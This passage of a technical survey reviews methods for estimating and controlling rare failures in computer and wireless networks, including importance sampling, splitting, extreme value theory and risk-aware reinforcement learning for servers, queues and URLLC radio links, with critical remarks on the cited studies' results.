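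A failure probability of 0.01 is also fairly high, since it gives an ordinary learner about 100 failures in 10,000 periods. Siew and colleagues avoided a rate of 0.001 because failures would then add little to the expected cost. At that rate, with a failure penalty of 500, a backup would be worth only 0.5 per period. Testing the method on rarer failures would require larger penalties. For example, a penalty of 5,000 at a rate of 0.001 would keep the backup worth 5 per period but give the ordinary learner a tenth as many examples.

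### Drone teams that lose members

Training with more failures does not always help. Lamenza, de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, trained simulated drones to collect data from sensors on the ground. Each mission started with one to eight drones and up to 36 sensors, and lasted at most 500 seconds. After every time step, each drone failed permanently with probability p, but the simulator never removed the last remaining drone.

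They trained policies with three values of p and tested each policy on 2,000 missions per setting:

| p in training | Success, no losses in test | Success, p = 0.002 in test | Mean time, no losses in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.60% | 99.66% | 31.2 s |
| 0.0005 | 99.09% | 98.92% | 36.2 s |
| 0.002 | 99.60% | 99.60% | 32.9 s |

The policy trained without any drone losses did as well as the others. Each row comes from a single training run, so the slower times in the middle row may be due to chance. Losses may also have been too rare to matter much. If a time step lasts one second, a drone has only about a 6% chance of failing during a 31-second mission at p = 0.002.

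In another test, Lamenza and colleagues raised p as high as 1, which removes all but one drone after the first step. They compared two policies trained without drone losses, one always with five drones and the other with varying team sizes. Both started the test missions with five drones. As p rose, the success rate of the policy trained only with five drones fell sharply, while the other policy's stayed high.

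A team of eight drones produces eight times as much experience per step as a single drone, so choosing team sizes uniformly gives the learner relatively little practice with small teams. If each size's probability is instead proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of drones, about 37% of missions start with one drone and 5% with eight. This change raised the success rate by 3 percentage points on average and by 9.7 points for single drones.

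These results are compatible with *FIRE* because the two tasks require different kinds of learning. When a team of five loses a drone, the remaining four face much the same problem as a team of four starting a mission with fewer sensors. Varying the team size therefore teaches the drones how to continue after a loss, even if no drone fails in training. The drones also have little reason to prepare for losses, because they cannot arrange for a spare and a single drone finishes in about two minutes on average, well within the time limit.

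A backup has to be in place before the server fails, and whether it is worth its cost depends on how often servers fail. Starting some training runs with a server already down would be the counterpart of varying the size of a drone team. It would teach the controller where to move the service after a crash, but not whether to set up a backup beforehand. If a drone operator could send a spare at extra cost, training would likewise have to reflect how often drones are lost.

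### Shared servers, uncertain rates and overload

The basic model has one user. Thirteen users with 90 possible actions each have about 2.5 × 10²⁵ joint actions, and their choices affect one another because they share servers. Siew and colleagues model each user's computing delay as 1/(x − load), where x is the server's capacity. On a server with capacity 10, raising the load from 6 to 9 increases the delay from 0.25 to 1. When a server fails, all its users may turn to the same backup server at once. But for users with separate services, the delay formula counts each user's load at the main server even while the backup is handling it, so it omits the congestion at the backup.

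Knowing the failure rate matters less if the decision is clear-cut. In the example, a backup that costs 2 per period is worthwhile if the failure probability is above 0.004. An operator who assumes 0.01 when the true rate is 0.003 spends 2 per period to save 1.5, a net loss of 0.5. The opposite mistake leaves the operator without a backup and loses 3 per period. A thousand periods of records would contain about three failures at a rate of 0.003 and ten at 0.01, which is usually enough to tell whether the rate is above or below 0.004.

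The assumption that failures do not depend on the controller's actions also requires all servers to be equally reliable. If one server fails in 1.5% of periods and another in 0.5%, moving an unprotected service to the better server saves 5 per period. The chance of failure then depends on where the controller puts the service, which ImRE's weights do not account for.

Overload violates the assumption more seriously. Siew and colleagues list it as a cause of server failure, but the failure probability in their model does not rise with load. If crowding services onto one server raises its failure probability from 0.01 to 0.03, ImRE still weights each simulated failure as if the probability were 0.01 and underestimates the expected failure cost by two-thirds. A crash can also push users onto a backup server and overload it, just as a failed power line can overload others in the grid.

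## Queues and wireless services that break down in stages

A simulator can trigger a server crash on demand, but overload usually develops through a rare sequence of many common steps. Jobs keep arriving a little faster than the server finishes them, until the buffer of waiting jobs is full.

Suppose that 0.7 jobs arrive on average in the time the server takes to finish one, so the load ρ is 0.7. The queue is usually short. In the standard model of a queue with room for K jobs, the buffer is full for a fraction (1 − ρ)ρᴷ/(1 − ρᴷ⁺¹) of the time, which is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ for K = 40.

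REASA does not apply to this failure because it requires that normal dynamics never lead into a rare-event state, and here only normal arrivals can fill the buffer. A designer can still make arrivals more frequent, but then every arrival and every completed job contributes a factor to the run's weight.

### Changing the rates in a queue

This works very well with a single queue. If the simulation swaps the arrival and service rates, the queue tends to grow. Each arrival has weight 0.7 and each completed job has weight 1/0.7. A run that climbs from one job to 40 has 39 more arrivals than completions whatever path it takes, so all such runs have the same weight, 0.7³⁹, and the weights add no noise.

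Zhao and Chen (2025), in *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, study a harder case with two queues in series, where every job passes through one station and then another. Jobs arrive at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, and the first station can finish 0.46 jobs per unit of time and the second 0.44. The classic method swaps the arrival rate with the second station's service rate, so each arrival has weight 0.1/0.44, or about 0.23, and each completion at the second station has weight 4.4.

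These factors balance while the second station is busy. But the simulation also draws completions for the second station when it is idle. These completions don't change the network, but each one multiplies the weight by 4.4, so ten multiply it by about 2.7 million. Runs in which jobs pile up at the first station while the second is idle can therefore dominate the estimate.

For these rates, no fixed change to the arrival and service rates stays efficient as the overflow becomes rarer. Dupuis and Wang showed that, under general conditions, efficient schemes exist if the altered distribution can depend on the run so far. ASA also has this flexibility because it adjusts each state's transition probabilities separately.

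Zhao and Chen instead attach the weights to states. They simulate a busier network that is still stable. In one version it holds at least 20 jobs about 24% of the time. The weight w(x) is the fraction of time that the original network spends in state x, divided by the same fraction for the busier network. These fractions are usually unknown, so a neural network learns w from a balance condition:

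w(x′) = average of w(x) P(x′|x)/Q(x′|x) over the states x that precede x′ in the busier network

Here P and Q are the one-step transition probabilities of the original and busier networks. The formula uses the ratio for a single step instead of a long product of ratios. The technique comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers use it to evaluate one policy with data from another.

The table gives the relative errors over 500 repetitions, each with about 100,000 simulated steps.

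| Jobs in the network | True probability | Classic method | Learned weights | Exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or more | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 57% | 19% | 15% |
| 18 or more | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 186% | 23% | 16% |
| 20 or more | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 324% | 45% | 17% |

The paper prints the first threshold as 18, but the probability in that row is for 16. The learned weights in the table come from the best of three busier networks, and the other two gave errors between 24% and 47%. Exact weights are available only because this small network has a known formula. The learning also failed unless Zhao and Chen included linear functions among those they used to check the balance condition, and they have no proof of why.

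### Control conditioned on a rare event

Operators can use an overflow probability to decide how large a buffer to install, but they also need to know what to do once an overload has begun. In *A Simulation-Based Algorithm for Ergodic Control of Markov Chains*, Bhatnagar, Borkar and Akarapu (2006) look for the policy with the lowest average cost given that a rare event is happening, which they describe as damage control.

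Conditioning on a rare event removes its probability from the calculation. If a server fails in one period in 1,000 and a failure costs 500, failures cost 0.5 per period on average, so a backup that costs 2 per period is not worthwhile. A calculation that conditions on the failure would still favor the backup, because it compares 2 with the full 500.

Conditioning on the event can even favour a policy that makes the event more likely. Suppose policy A causes an overload with probability 1/1,000 and policy B with probability 1/1,000,000, and an overload has a cost of 100 under A and 200 under B. A has the lower cost given an overload, but its average cost is 0.1, 500 times B's. The conditional objective therefore suits an emergency plan better than everyday operation.

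Bhatnagar and colleagues define the event through a function g, which might be 1 when a route is overloaded and 0 otherwise. The event is that the long-run average of g reaches a level α above its usual mean. Given this event, the system behaves like a Markov chain with altered transition probabilities:

p*(i, j) = e^(ζg(i)) p(i, j) V(j)/[ρV(i)]

V(j) is large for states from which overload is likely, ρ is now a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and ζ sets the strength of the change. Setting ζ = 0 gives the original chain. Entropic risk uses the same kind of exponential, so *An Actor-Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation* (2025) describes the method as a form of risk-sensitive control.

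The algorithm makes three kinds of update at different speeds:

1. The fastest updates estimate V and the cost from simulated transitions.
2. Slower updates change ζ by a small multiple of α − g. This raises ζ when overload is too infrequent in the simulation and lowers it when overload is too frequent.
3. The slowest updates perturb the policy's action probabilities slightly and use the resulting costs to estimate a direction of improvement.

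Because the speeds differ, each update can treat the slower quantities as constant and the faster ones as settled.

Bhatnagar and colleagues tested this on two parallel routes. In the smaller version, each route holds up to 10 flows, and the rare event occurs when the second route has more than 7 flows at least a quarter of the time. The cost function is the distance of the two flow counts from targets of 3 and 5. The learned policy mostly used the second route when it had few flows and the first route when the second was busy. Under this policy, the event's probability was about 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ over 50 time slots. The most accurate run took more than 11 billion simulated transitions, although the system has only 121 states. The method also stores transition probabilities for every state, so it is impractical for very large networks.

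The printed algorithm may contain an error. Its cost estimate for each state averages only the cost of the next step and reweights that cost to the original transition probabilities. This reweighting cancels the conditioning, and the policy minimises the next step's cost instead of the long-run cost during an overload. The code may be correct, but the paper doesn't compare the method with an ordinary routing policy, which would show whether conditioning made a difference.

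Rose, Mair and Garrahan (2020), in *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling*, use conditioning for a different purpose, to generate examples of rare behaviour. They give a run weight 1 if the event occurs and a smaller weight if it does not. The learner maximises the logarithm of this weight minus a penalty for departing from the original dynamics. Because of the penalty, it is trained to produce all the runs in the right proportions, rather than only those with the highest weight. The learner shows how failures happen, but an operator could not use it as a policy because it chooses the next state directly, including everything that chance would normally decide.

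### Splitting, step by step

Splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged and copies the runs that have come closer to failure. It needs a measure of progress, such as the number of waiting jobs, and a series of levels that end at the failure itself. A common version works as follows:

1. Start a fixed number of runs, and stop each one when it reaches the first level or the time limit.
2. Save the complete simulator state of every run that reached the level.
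3. Draw from the saved states, with repeats, until there are as many runs as before.
4. Continue each copy with fresh random numbers until it reaches the next level or the time limit.
5. Repeat this up to the last level, then multiply the fractions of runs that succeeded at each stage.

Sequential Monte Carlo is the wider family of methods that advance a population of runs in stages and resample it between stages.

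Suppose a failure has five stages and a run passes each with probability 0.1. The failure probability is then 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. If the stages are independent and each has M runs, the relative variance of the estimate is approximately the sum of (1 − pₖ)/(pₖM) over the stages, where pₖ is the probability of passing stage k. For M = 1,000, each stage contributes 0.9/100 = 0.009, the total is 0.045, and the relative error is √0.045, or about 21%. With 5,000 direct runs, the expected number of failures is 0.05, so about 95% of such experiments would contain no failures. Direct simulation would need about 2.2 million runs to match the 21% error.

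The stages are not fully independent. Only about 100 runs pass each stage, so each of those runs is copied about ten times, and the copies share whatever was unusual about the original. The true error may therefore exceed 21%. Repeating the whole procedure several times gives a more reliable measure of the error.

The error also depends on the number of levels. With the same 5,000 runs divided between two equally difficult stages, the formula gives an error of about 50%. Ten stages give about 21%, no better than five. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that efficiency depends strongly on where the levels lie. It also describes RESTART, a variant that merges copies when they fall back below a level.

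Splitting needs only a simulator that can save its state and resume with new random numbers, so it works without transition probabilities. It cannot help with a fibre cut that happens in a single jump, because there is no intermediate state to copy. It also wastes effort when its measure of progress is misleading. If a network usually overflows at its second station but the levels count only jobs at the first, splitting will mostly copy runs that are unlikely to lead to an overflow.

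### Copying runs during learning

The same idea can keep a policy gradient from vanishing. *Efficiency of Parallel and Restart Exploration Strategies in Model Free Stochastic Simulations* (Garcia, Bermolen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a controller that blocks new jobs once a queue reaches a threshold length and has to learn the best threshold. The gradient is proportional to the fraction of time the queue spends just below the threshold. With a load of 0.7 and a threshold of 40, that fraction is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. Even with a million samples, plain simulation estimated the probability of reaching the threshold as zero, which left the learner without a gradient.

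*Boosting reinforcement learning with sparse and rare rewards using Fleming-Viot particle systems* (Mastropietro, Majewski and colleagues, 2022) had proposed a remedy that runs many simulations at once. When the queue in one simulation becomes too short to matter, that simulation restarts as a copy of another whose queue is still long. According to Garcia and colleagues, about 1,000 simulations give accurate estimates, and the controller learns the right threshold in cases where the ordinary policy gradient fails to. The designer must know beforehand that short queues bring no reward.

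Running many independent simulations is a poorer substitute. Garcia and colleagues prove, for simple random walks, that dividing a fixed computing budget among too many runs makes the chance of success fall exponentially, because each run needs time to reach a high level. When a queue with arrival rate 0.7 and service rate 1 fills up, it typically grows by about 0.3 jobs per unit of time. Growing from empty to 40 jobs then takes about 133 units, so much shorter runs will almost never reach that length.

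### A wireless service that does not recover

In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (May 2026), López and Azarbahram apply splitting to a wireless service that must deliver data with little delay. Their model treats the whole path from user to application as one queue. Work arrives at a constant 70% of nominal capacity. Random stress reduces the capacity, which then gradually recovers. When capacity falls below the arriving load, a backlog builds. The delay is the backlog divided by the current capacity.

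A high delay alone does not count as a failure. The service fails if its delay exceeds 100 milliseconds and then stays above that limit for five seconds. The measure of progress has to cover both parts, so it adds the delay, as a fraction of the limit and capped at 1, to the fraction of the five seconds that has passed. The four levels are:

- a delay of 10 milliseconds
- a delay of 100 milliseconds
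- half of the recovery period gone with the delay still too high
- the full five seconds gone.

At each level, the program keeps starting runs until it has made at least 100 attempts and at least 20 have succeeded, unless it first uses up the total budget of five million time steps. Difficult stages therefore get more attempts. Each simulated minute takes 1,200 steps, so the same budget allows only about 4,167 direct runs, and the smallest non-zero estimate possible from them is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. López and Azarbahram found that splitting was clearly better for failure probabilities below about 10⁻³, and they calculate that it can estimate probabilities as low as about 10⁻⁸.

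These estimates are still rough. Stopping after 20 successes biases the estimate for each stage upwards by up to about 5%, according to their formulas, and gives it a relative standard error of up to about 22%. Over four independent stages, the bias can reach 22% and the error about 45%. That is accurate enough to distinguish one failure in 10,000 from one in a million, but not to reliably rank two remedies that differ by a fifth.

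López and Azarbahram therefore compare remedies from the same saved states. When the delay first exceeds 100 milliseconds, the program saves the state and simulates 25 continuations under each remedy. The remedies speed up recovery by different amounts, and stronger ones cost more. The program chooses the remedy with the lowest value of

ln p + cost

where p is the estimated probability of reaching the next level. In a set of five remedies, the strongest triples the recovery rate and has a cost of 1, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces p by a factor of at least e, about 2.7, compared with doing nothing. The service then resumes from the saved state with new random numbers, so the trial runs do not determine what happens to it.

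Larger sets of remedies often reduced the probability of non-recovery. The program mostly chose low-cost remedies under mild stress and stronger ones under heavy stress. But it ran only 25 continuations, and if each has a probability p = 0.1 of reaching the next level under a given remedy, there is a 7% chance that none does. The estimate of p is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the program chooses that remedy regardless of its cost, unless it sets a minimum for p.

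This procedure chooses from a short list at one point in the failure and does not learn a full policy. The saved states also come from a service that had taken no earlier action. A controller that acted when the delay reached 50 milliseconds would hit the limit less often and in different conditions, so its designer would have to generate new states.

López and Azarbahram also replaced the physical model with a learned one. They trained a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, to generate the next 16 delays from the last 64, giving extra weight to periods close to failure. Its failure estimates closely followed those of the physical model over a range of loads, and splitting again reached rarer failures than direct simulation did.

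The training data came from 20,000 runs of the same physical model, so the test shows that a neural network can imitate a simulator, but not that it can predict a real network. On a live service, 20,000 one-minute runs would take about two weeks and, if the service was quiet, might include very few near-failures to learn from.

### Events that nobody anticipated

All these methods need a simulator that can produce the failure. In *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025) argue that this may not be possible for the most serious threats to mobile networks. They are concerned with "unknown unknowns", disruptive events that nobody foresaw during design. These could arise from causes such as design oversights, political instability, deliberate attacks and phenomena unknown to science.

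They begin with the proposition that an event with probability ε and average loss L contributes εL to the expected loss, and that this contribution goes to zero as ε does. They conclude that a system trained to minimise expected loss will not prepare for extremely rare events, whatever loss function the designer chooses.

That conclusion is too strong, because the proposition holds the loss fixed while the probability shrinks. A rare significant event has a loss large enough to make up for its low probability, so it still affects the total.

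The rest of the argument does not depend on the proposition. The designer knows neither ε nor L for an event that nobody has thought of, and so cannot choose a penalty that compensates for its rarity. Importance sampling and splitting do not help either, because the event is missing from the simulator. Matthiesen and colleagues consider generating synthetic data for such events equally futile.

One proposal is for the network to keep learning after deployment and adapt once a catastrophic event has happened, using causal learning to speed this up. Causal learning looks for relationships that remain true when conditions change. After a storm destroys a mast, for example, a weak signal will still cause transmission errors, but the usual daily pattern of traffic may no longer hold. A controller that relies on the link between signal strength and errors has less to relearn.

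Matthiesen and colleagues do not test this proposal experimentally, and acknowledge serious difficulties. The controller has to explore in order to adapt, and a failed experiment during disaster relief could cut off communications at a critical moment. They cite evidence that two widely used algorithms, one of them PPO, cannot adapt to such severe changes, although an added exploration strategy helps PPO. The controller may also fail to recognise a disaster, because it observes only a small part of its environment and a disaster can produce readings that also occur in normal operation.

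Online learning is also limited by how fast it adapts. If adapting takes 10,000 trials, a controller that makes a decision every 50 milliseconds needs about eight minutes, while one that decides every hour needs more than a year. Online learning may therefore suit transmission scheduling much better than capacity planning. It also begins only after the event, when it is too late to install a spare link or a larger battery.

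Matthiesen and colleagues accept that large language models might handle many unanticipated events, since these models perform better in unfamiliar situations than statistical learning theory can explain. López and Azarbahram define failure by its effect, a delay that stays too high, so a remedy that clears the backlog may also work even if nobody foresaw what caused it. The remedy will not work if the same event disables it, for instance by cutting power to the spare capacity.

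Many costly failures have familiar causes. *FIRE* lists system overload, hardware faults and malicious attacks as causes of server failure, and cites an average cost of about $740,000 for a data-centre outage in 2016. This average does not separate anticipated causes from unanticipated ones, so an operator cannot use it to decide how to divide effort between them. But an operator can already simulate overloads and hardware faults, whereas a controller that learned only online would have to learn about them from real outages.

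## Radio links that must almost never fail

In López and Azarbahram's model, a wireless service fails only after its delay has stayed too high for five seconds. A robot arm that receives its movement commands by radio may not be able to wait even 50 milliseconds. Ultra-reliable low-latency communication (URLLC) is the class of 5G mobile service for such machines, and it counts a packet that arrives after its deadline as lost. *A Comprehensive Survey of 5G URLLC and Challenges in the 6G Era* (Haque, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual targets as 99.999% delivery and a delay of at most 1 millisecond.

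Under the minimum requirement set by 3GPP, the mobile standards body, the radio link must deliver 32 bytes within 1 millisecond with a failure probability of at most 0.00001 (Bennis, Debbah and Poor, 2018, *Ultra-Reliable and Low-Latency Wireless Communication*). Bennis, Debbah and Poor stress that users need the whole path to be this reliable, not just the radio link. If a round trip may take only 1 millisecond, the speed of light alone limits the distance to about 150 km.

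### Why average throughput is the wrong measure

An internet phone call can tolerate 50 milliseconds of queueing and 2% packet loss, according to Haque and colleagues, whereas automation typically needs a delay of at most 1 millisecond and 99.9999% reliability. Typical 4G links lose about 1% of blocks and resend them, but a 1-millisecond deadline often leaves no time for that. Short deadlines also require short packets, which make error-correcting codes less effective.

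Suppose a link carries one command per millisecond and loses 1% of them. Its average throughput is the same whether it loses one command every tenth of a second or a hundred in a row every ten seconds. A robot can get through a 1-millisecond gap by continuing its last movement, but after 100 milliseconds without commands it may have hit something. Even at 99.999% reliability, the link loses 864 commands a day, so it still matters when the losses occur.

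Failures this rare are also hard to learn from, because measuring their rate to within 10% takes about ten million independent packets. In *Statistical Tools and Methodologies for Ultrareliable Low-Latency Communication*, López, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) write that machine learning may not suit strict URLLC requirements, partly because large training datasets are scarce and a learned controller needs time to compute each decision.

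### Extrapolating from the largest delays

Extreme value theory is the statistics of very large observations. It makes use of delays that are long but not yet disastrous. The peaks-over-threshold method works as follows:

1. Choose a high threshold u.
2. Record how far each delay above u exceeds it.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to these excesses.
4. Use the fitted curve to estimate the probability of delays longer than those in the data.

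If a fraction p of delays exceeds u, the fitted probability of a delay longer than x is

P(delay > x) = p [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess. The shape ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes p e^(−(x − u)/σ), an exponential tail. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail than the exponential, and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a finite maximum value. If ξ is 1 or more, the average excess is infinite, and so is the CVaR.

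A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan justifies this choice of curve. For a wide class of distributions, the distribution of the excesses over u approaches a generalised Pareto distribution as u rises. The theorem does not determine how high u must be. Setting u too low may distort the fit, while setting it too high leaves too few excesses to estimate σ and ξ well.

Suppose 1% of delays exceed 5 milliseconds and the scale is 1 millisecond. Solving the formula for the delay that a fraction r of packets exceeds gives

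x = u + (σ/ξ) [(p/r)^ξ − 1]

For one packet in 100,000, p/r is 1,000. The table gives the results in milliseconds.

| Shape ξ | Delay exceeded once in 1,000 | Delay exceeded once in 100,000 | Average of the delays beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3 | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 15.0 | 17.2 |
| 0.3 | 8.3 | 28.1 | 39.5 |

The delay that one packet in 1,000 exceeds differs by less than a millisecond between shapes ξ = 0.1 and ξ = 0.3, but the delay that one in 100,000 exceeds differs by 13 milliseconds. If the application has a 20-millisecond deadline, the link misses it for about one packet in a million at ξ = 0.1, which comfortably meets a 99.999% target, and for about 34 in a million at ξ = 0.3, which fails the target.

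A modest sample cannot reliably distinguish the two cases. With k excesses, the standard error of the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. Ten thousand packets give 100 excesses, so an estimate of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.11. The 95% interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.32, so the delay that one packet in 100,000 exceeds could be anywhere from 10 to 30 milliseconds, even if σ is known exactly. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 300,000 packets. That is far fewer than the ten million needed to count the failures directly, but the smaller sample is enough only if the fitted curve holds well beyond the data.

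Extrapolating from moderate delays to the worst ones will not work if the two have different causes. For example, delays from ordinary queueing contain no information about delays caused by a forklift parked in front of the antenna. The measure of harm must also vary in size. Extreme value theory can extrapolate from how late packets were, such as 3 or 7 milliseconds, but not from a record of only whether each packet was delivered or lost.

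### Extreme-value critics

If each batch has 2,000 runs and the objective is the CVaR of the worst 0.2%, the ordinary estimate uses only the four worst runs. An estimate based on extreme value theory can also use the next-worst runs.

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies extreme value theory to the critic, the network that estimates the returns from each action. The critic estimates the whole distribution of returns. It learns most of the distribution as the usual set of quantiles, but represents the worst 4% with a generalised Pareto distribution whose shape and scale depend on the state and action. The policy then minimises the CVaR of the combined distribution.

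The method, EVAC, was tested on simulated robots. In one task, each step on which the half cheetah ran faster than a set limit carried a 5% chance of a penalty of 50. After training, EVAC's policies exceeded the limit on 2.9% of steps, compared with 17% to 41% for three other risk-averse methods, and earned about as much total reward as the best alternative. For a simulated walker, EVAC reduced risky steps to 3.0%, compared with 15% to 20% for the other methods, but its reward was 173, while the highest-scoring method earned 588.

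These penalties are not very rare. A cheetah that runs too fast for 100 steps receives five on average. EVAC also fits its tail to the critic's estimated quantiles, not directly to observed returns. If the critic was never trained on a disaster, the fitted tail is not directly based on one either.

The accompanying proof overstates the reduction in variance. It compares an ordinary estimate of an extreme quantile with an estimate from the excesses alone, and assumes that the threshold is known. With a threshold at the 96% quantile, the formulas give a 33-fold reduction in variance for the 99% quantile. But they assume the same number of samples for both estimates, although only 4% of returns exceed the threshold. When both estimates start from the same data, the reduction is only about 1.3-fold. Any larger benefit must come from the assumed shape of the tail.

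### Extreme-value policy gradients

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, fit the tail to the total costs of complete runs. Their algorithm, POTPG, repeats these steps:

1. Simulate a batch of runs and record the total cost of each.
2. Test 20 thresholds, from the 79% to the 98% quantile, and choose a low one above which the generalised Pareto curve fits acceptably.
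3. Calculate the CVaR from the fitted curve. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, use the ordinary estimate.
4. Change one policy parameter slightly, simulate again with the same random numbers, and see how much the CVaR changes.
5. Do this for every parameter, then update the policy.

For a worst fraction τ, the CVaR in step 3 is

CVaR = u + σ/(1 − ξ) × {1 + [(p/τ)^ξ − 1]/ξ}

In a batch of 2,000 runs, these thresholds leave 40 to 420 excesses to fit, instead of the four runs that determine the ordinary estimate.

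Davar and colleagues first tested POTPG on costs that followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly, so the fitted curve had the right form. Over 50 repetitions, POTPG approached the best policy faster than the ordinary CVaR gradient. Its advantage grew as they raised ξ from 0.4 to 0.8.

The main application was financial hedging. A bank has sold an option and can offset part of its risk by buying other options, which are expensive. The policy's only parameter is the fraction of one type of risk to offset, and it is chosen to minimise the average of the worst 0.1% of losses. With 1,000 simulated price paths, the worst 0.1% is a single path, so the ordinary estimate depends on that path alone. POTPG's errors were much smaller, and its advantage was greater with 1,000 paths than with 10,000. Neither method converged exactly to the best fraction, about 0.60, because both estimates are biased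 in finite samples.

Step 4 makes POTPG impractical for neural networks. A network with 100,000 parameters would need 100,000 extra batches for every update. In October 2026, Pérez Mendoza and Godin removed this obstacle. They fit the curve with simple formulas for the mean m and variance v of the excesses:

ξ = (1 − m²/v)/2 and σ = m(1 + m²/v)/2

A computer can differentiate these formulas automatically, so one batch gives the gradient for all the parameters, with the threshold held fixed. The formula for ξ always gives a value below 0.5, so it underestimates the danger if the true tail is heavier than that.

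They too tested the method on hedging, with a neural network that adjusts the bank's holding daily for 63 days. The share price occasionally jumps upwards, which makes the option costly for the bank. They trained one policy with the ordinary CVaR estimate and another with the fitted tail, both on the worst 0.1% of losses.

On 100,000 ordinary price paths, the policies performed almost identically, both with an average loss of −1.31 (a small gain). Pérez Mendoza and Godin then tested them on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% with the largest option payoffs. The policy trained with the fitted tail had an average loss of 10.0, compared with 17.5 for the ordinary policy, and a 95% quantile of 35.5, compared with 49.2. The advantage persisted when they varied the number of training paths from 50,000 to 400,000.

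Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that this does not imply an equal reduction in risk under ordinary conditions. The extreme set contains only one path in 1,000, so its contribution lowers the overall average by less than 0.01. The two tests are also hard to reconcile. About 100 of the 100,000 ordinary paths should belong to the extreme set, and the ordinary policy should lose more than 49.2 on about five of those, yet its largest loss on any of the 100,000 paths was 50.1.

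Neither hedging study tested a network. Packet delays may suit the method, since they vary in size and often have heavy tails. But the researchers trained the hedging policies on simulated prices whose distribution they chose. A network operator would first need a simulator that accurately reproduces the tail of the delay distribution.

### Synthetic extreme data

If recorded data contain too few extreme network conditions, a designer can try to generate more, as Kasgari and colleagues do with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two neural networks together, one to produce artificial data and the other to detect them. The first network improves until the second can no longer distinguish the artificial data from real data.

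If the recordings contain weak signals on one day and heavy interference on another, a generator might combine the two, so a controller can learn to respond before they occur together in practice.

Synthetic data cannot show how often the combination will occur. If a condition occurs once in 100,000 recordings, a set of 10,000 will probably contain no example of it. A GAN trained on that set can produce a million more records without adding any evidence about the condition's frequency. That frequency matters whenever protection uses resources, as it did with backup servers. Importance sampling could correct the frequencies if the designer knew each condition's probability in reality and under the generator, but a GAN does not provide the probabilities of its samples.

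The generator's design also limits how heavy the tail can be. Many GANs turn normally distributed random numbers into data through layers whose output grows at most in proportion to their input. The resulting delays cannot have a heavier tail than a normal distribution, so such a generator would make very long delays far too rare in the example with ξ = 0.3. Generating the logarithm of the delay allows a heavier tail, but that is also an assumption about delays nobody has recorded. In extreme value theory, the assumption is at least a single number that an engineer can vary.

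### Outages in a row on a factory floor

In *Towards Ultra-Reliable 6G in-X Subnetworks*, Salehi, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) train a controller to prevent long runs of failures. It manages one radio link inside a factory while five neighbouring networks cause interference. At every step, the controller chooses the transmission power and the length of the coded packet. Increasing either improves reliability but uses more energy. The controller observes the previous step's channel quality, the current number of consecutive outages and the link's availability so far.

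An outage here is a step on which the calculated probability of losing the packet exceeds 0.00001, even if the packet arrives. Availability is the fraction of steps without an outage, and the target is 99%. The main measure of reliability is the fraction of steps on which the link has had more than five outages in a row. The reward increases with energy efficiency and falls with every outage beyond the fifth.

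Salehi and colleagues trained 20 models with each of five standard learning algorithms and tested every model for a million steps.

| Method | Fraction of steps with more than five outages in a row | Share of maximum resources |
|---|---|---|
| Always maximum resources | 0.00004 | 100% |
| SAC | 0.000096 | 37.6% |
| TD3 | 0.00013 | 55.3% |
| PPO | 0.00018 | 23.7% |
| DDPG | 0.00021 | 47.2% |
| A2C | 0.0011 | 22.6% |
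| Random allocation | 0.10 | 5.4% |

Soft actor-critic (SAC), which encourages the policy to keep its actions varied during training, was the only learned method whose average availability met the target. Always using maximum resources achieved 99.3% availability, so there was little room for improvement.

A policy can do well on the consecutive-outage measure while failing most of the time. Suppose it repeatedly sends five packets at minimal power and a sixth at full power. If every sixth transmission succeeds, the policy never has more than five outages in a row, and it uses only about 17% of the maximum resources. When Salehi and colleagues gave energy efficiency ten times as much weight, PPO's policies used 17.7% of the resources and had an availability of 23%, yet they exceeded five consecutive outages on only 0.05% of steps. These averages are close to what the five-and-one pattern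 would produce, although they cannot prove that PPO learned it. Evaluations therefore need to report availability alongside the outage measure.

Meeting both targets still does not guarantee 99.999% delivery, the usual URLLC target. During the 1% of steps with an outage, the chance of losing a packet could be anything above 0.001%. If that chance averages 10%, the link loses one packet in 1,000. To reach 99.999% delivery overall, it would have to average less than 0.1% during outages.

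SAC's advantage also depended on the weight given to energy efficiency. When Salehi and colleagues cut that weight to a tenth, the other four algorithms all had fewer long outages than SAC, though they used 50% to 95% of maximum resources, compared with SAC's 37%. Under much stronger interference, long outages took up about 1% of steps even at full power, and no choice of power and packet length could reduce that share.

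Computing time may also be a problem. SAC took 0.16 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor, about a sixth of a 1-millisecond deadline. Bennis and colleagues say a short 5G transmission slot lasts 0.071 milliseconds, so a controller that had to decide in every such slot would need to be more than twice as fast as SAC.

### Sharing a cell with broadband users

In *Risk-Aware Safe Hierarchical Learning for Robust eMBB-URLLC Resource Allocation in O-RAN*, Hussain, Gurer and colleagues (2026) study a mobile cell with six URLLC users and eight broadband users. One learned policy divides the radio resources between the two services every second, and two others assign them to individual users every 10 milliseconds. A fixed rule then checks whether each URLLC user has enough capacity and, if not, moves up to two of the cell's 24 resource blocks from broadband users to URLLC users.

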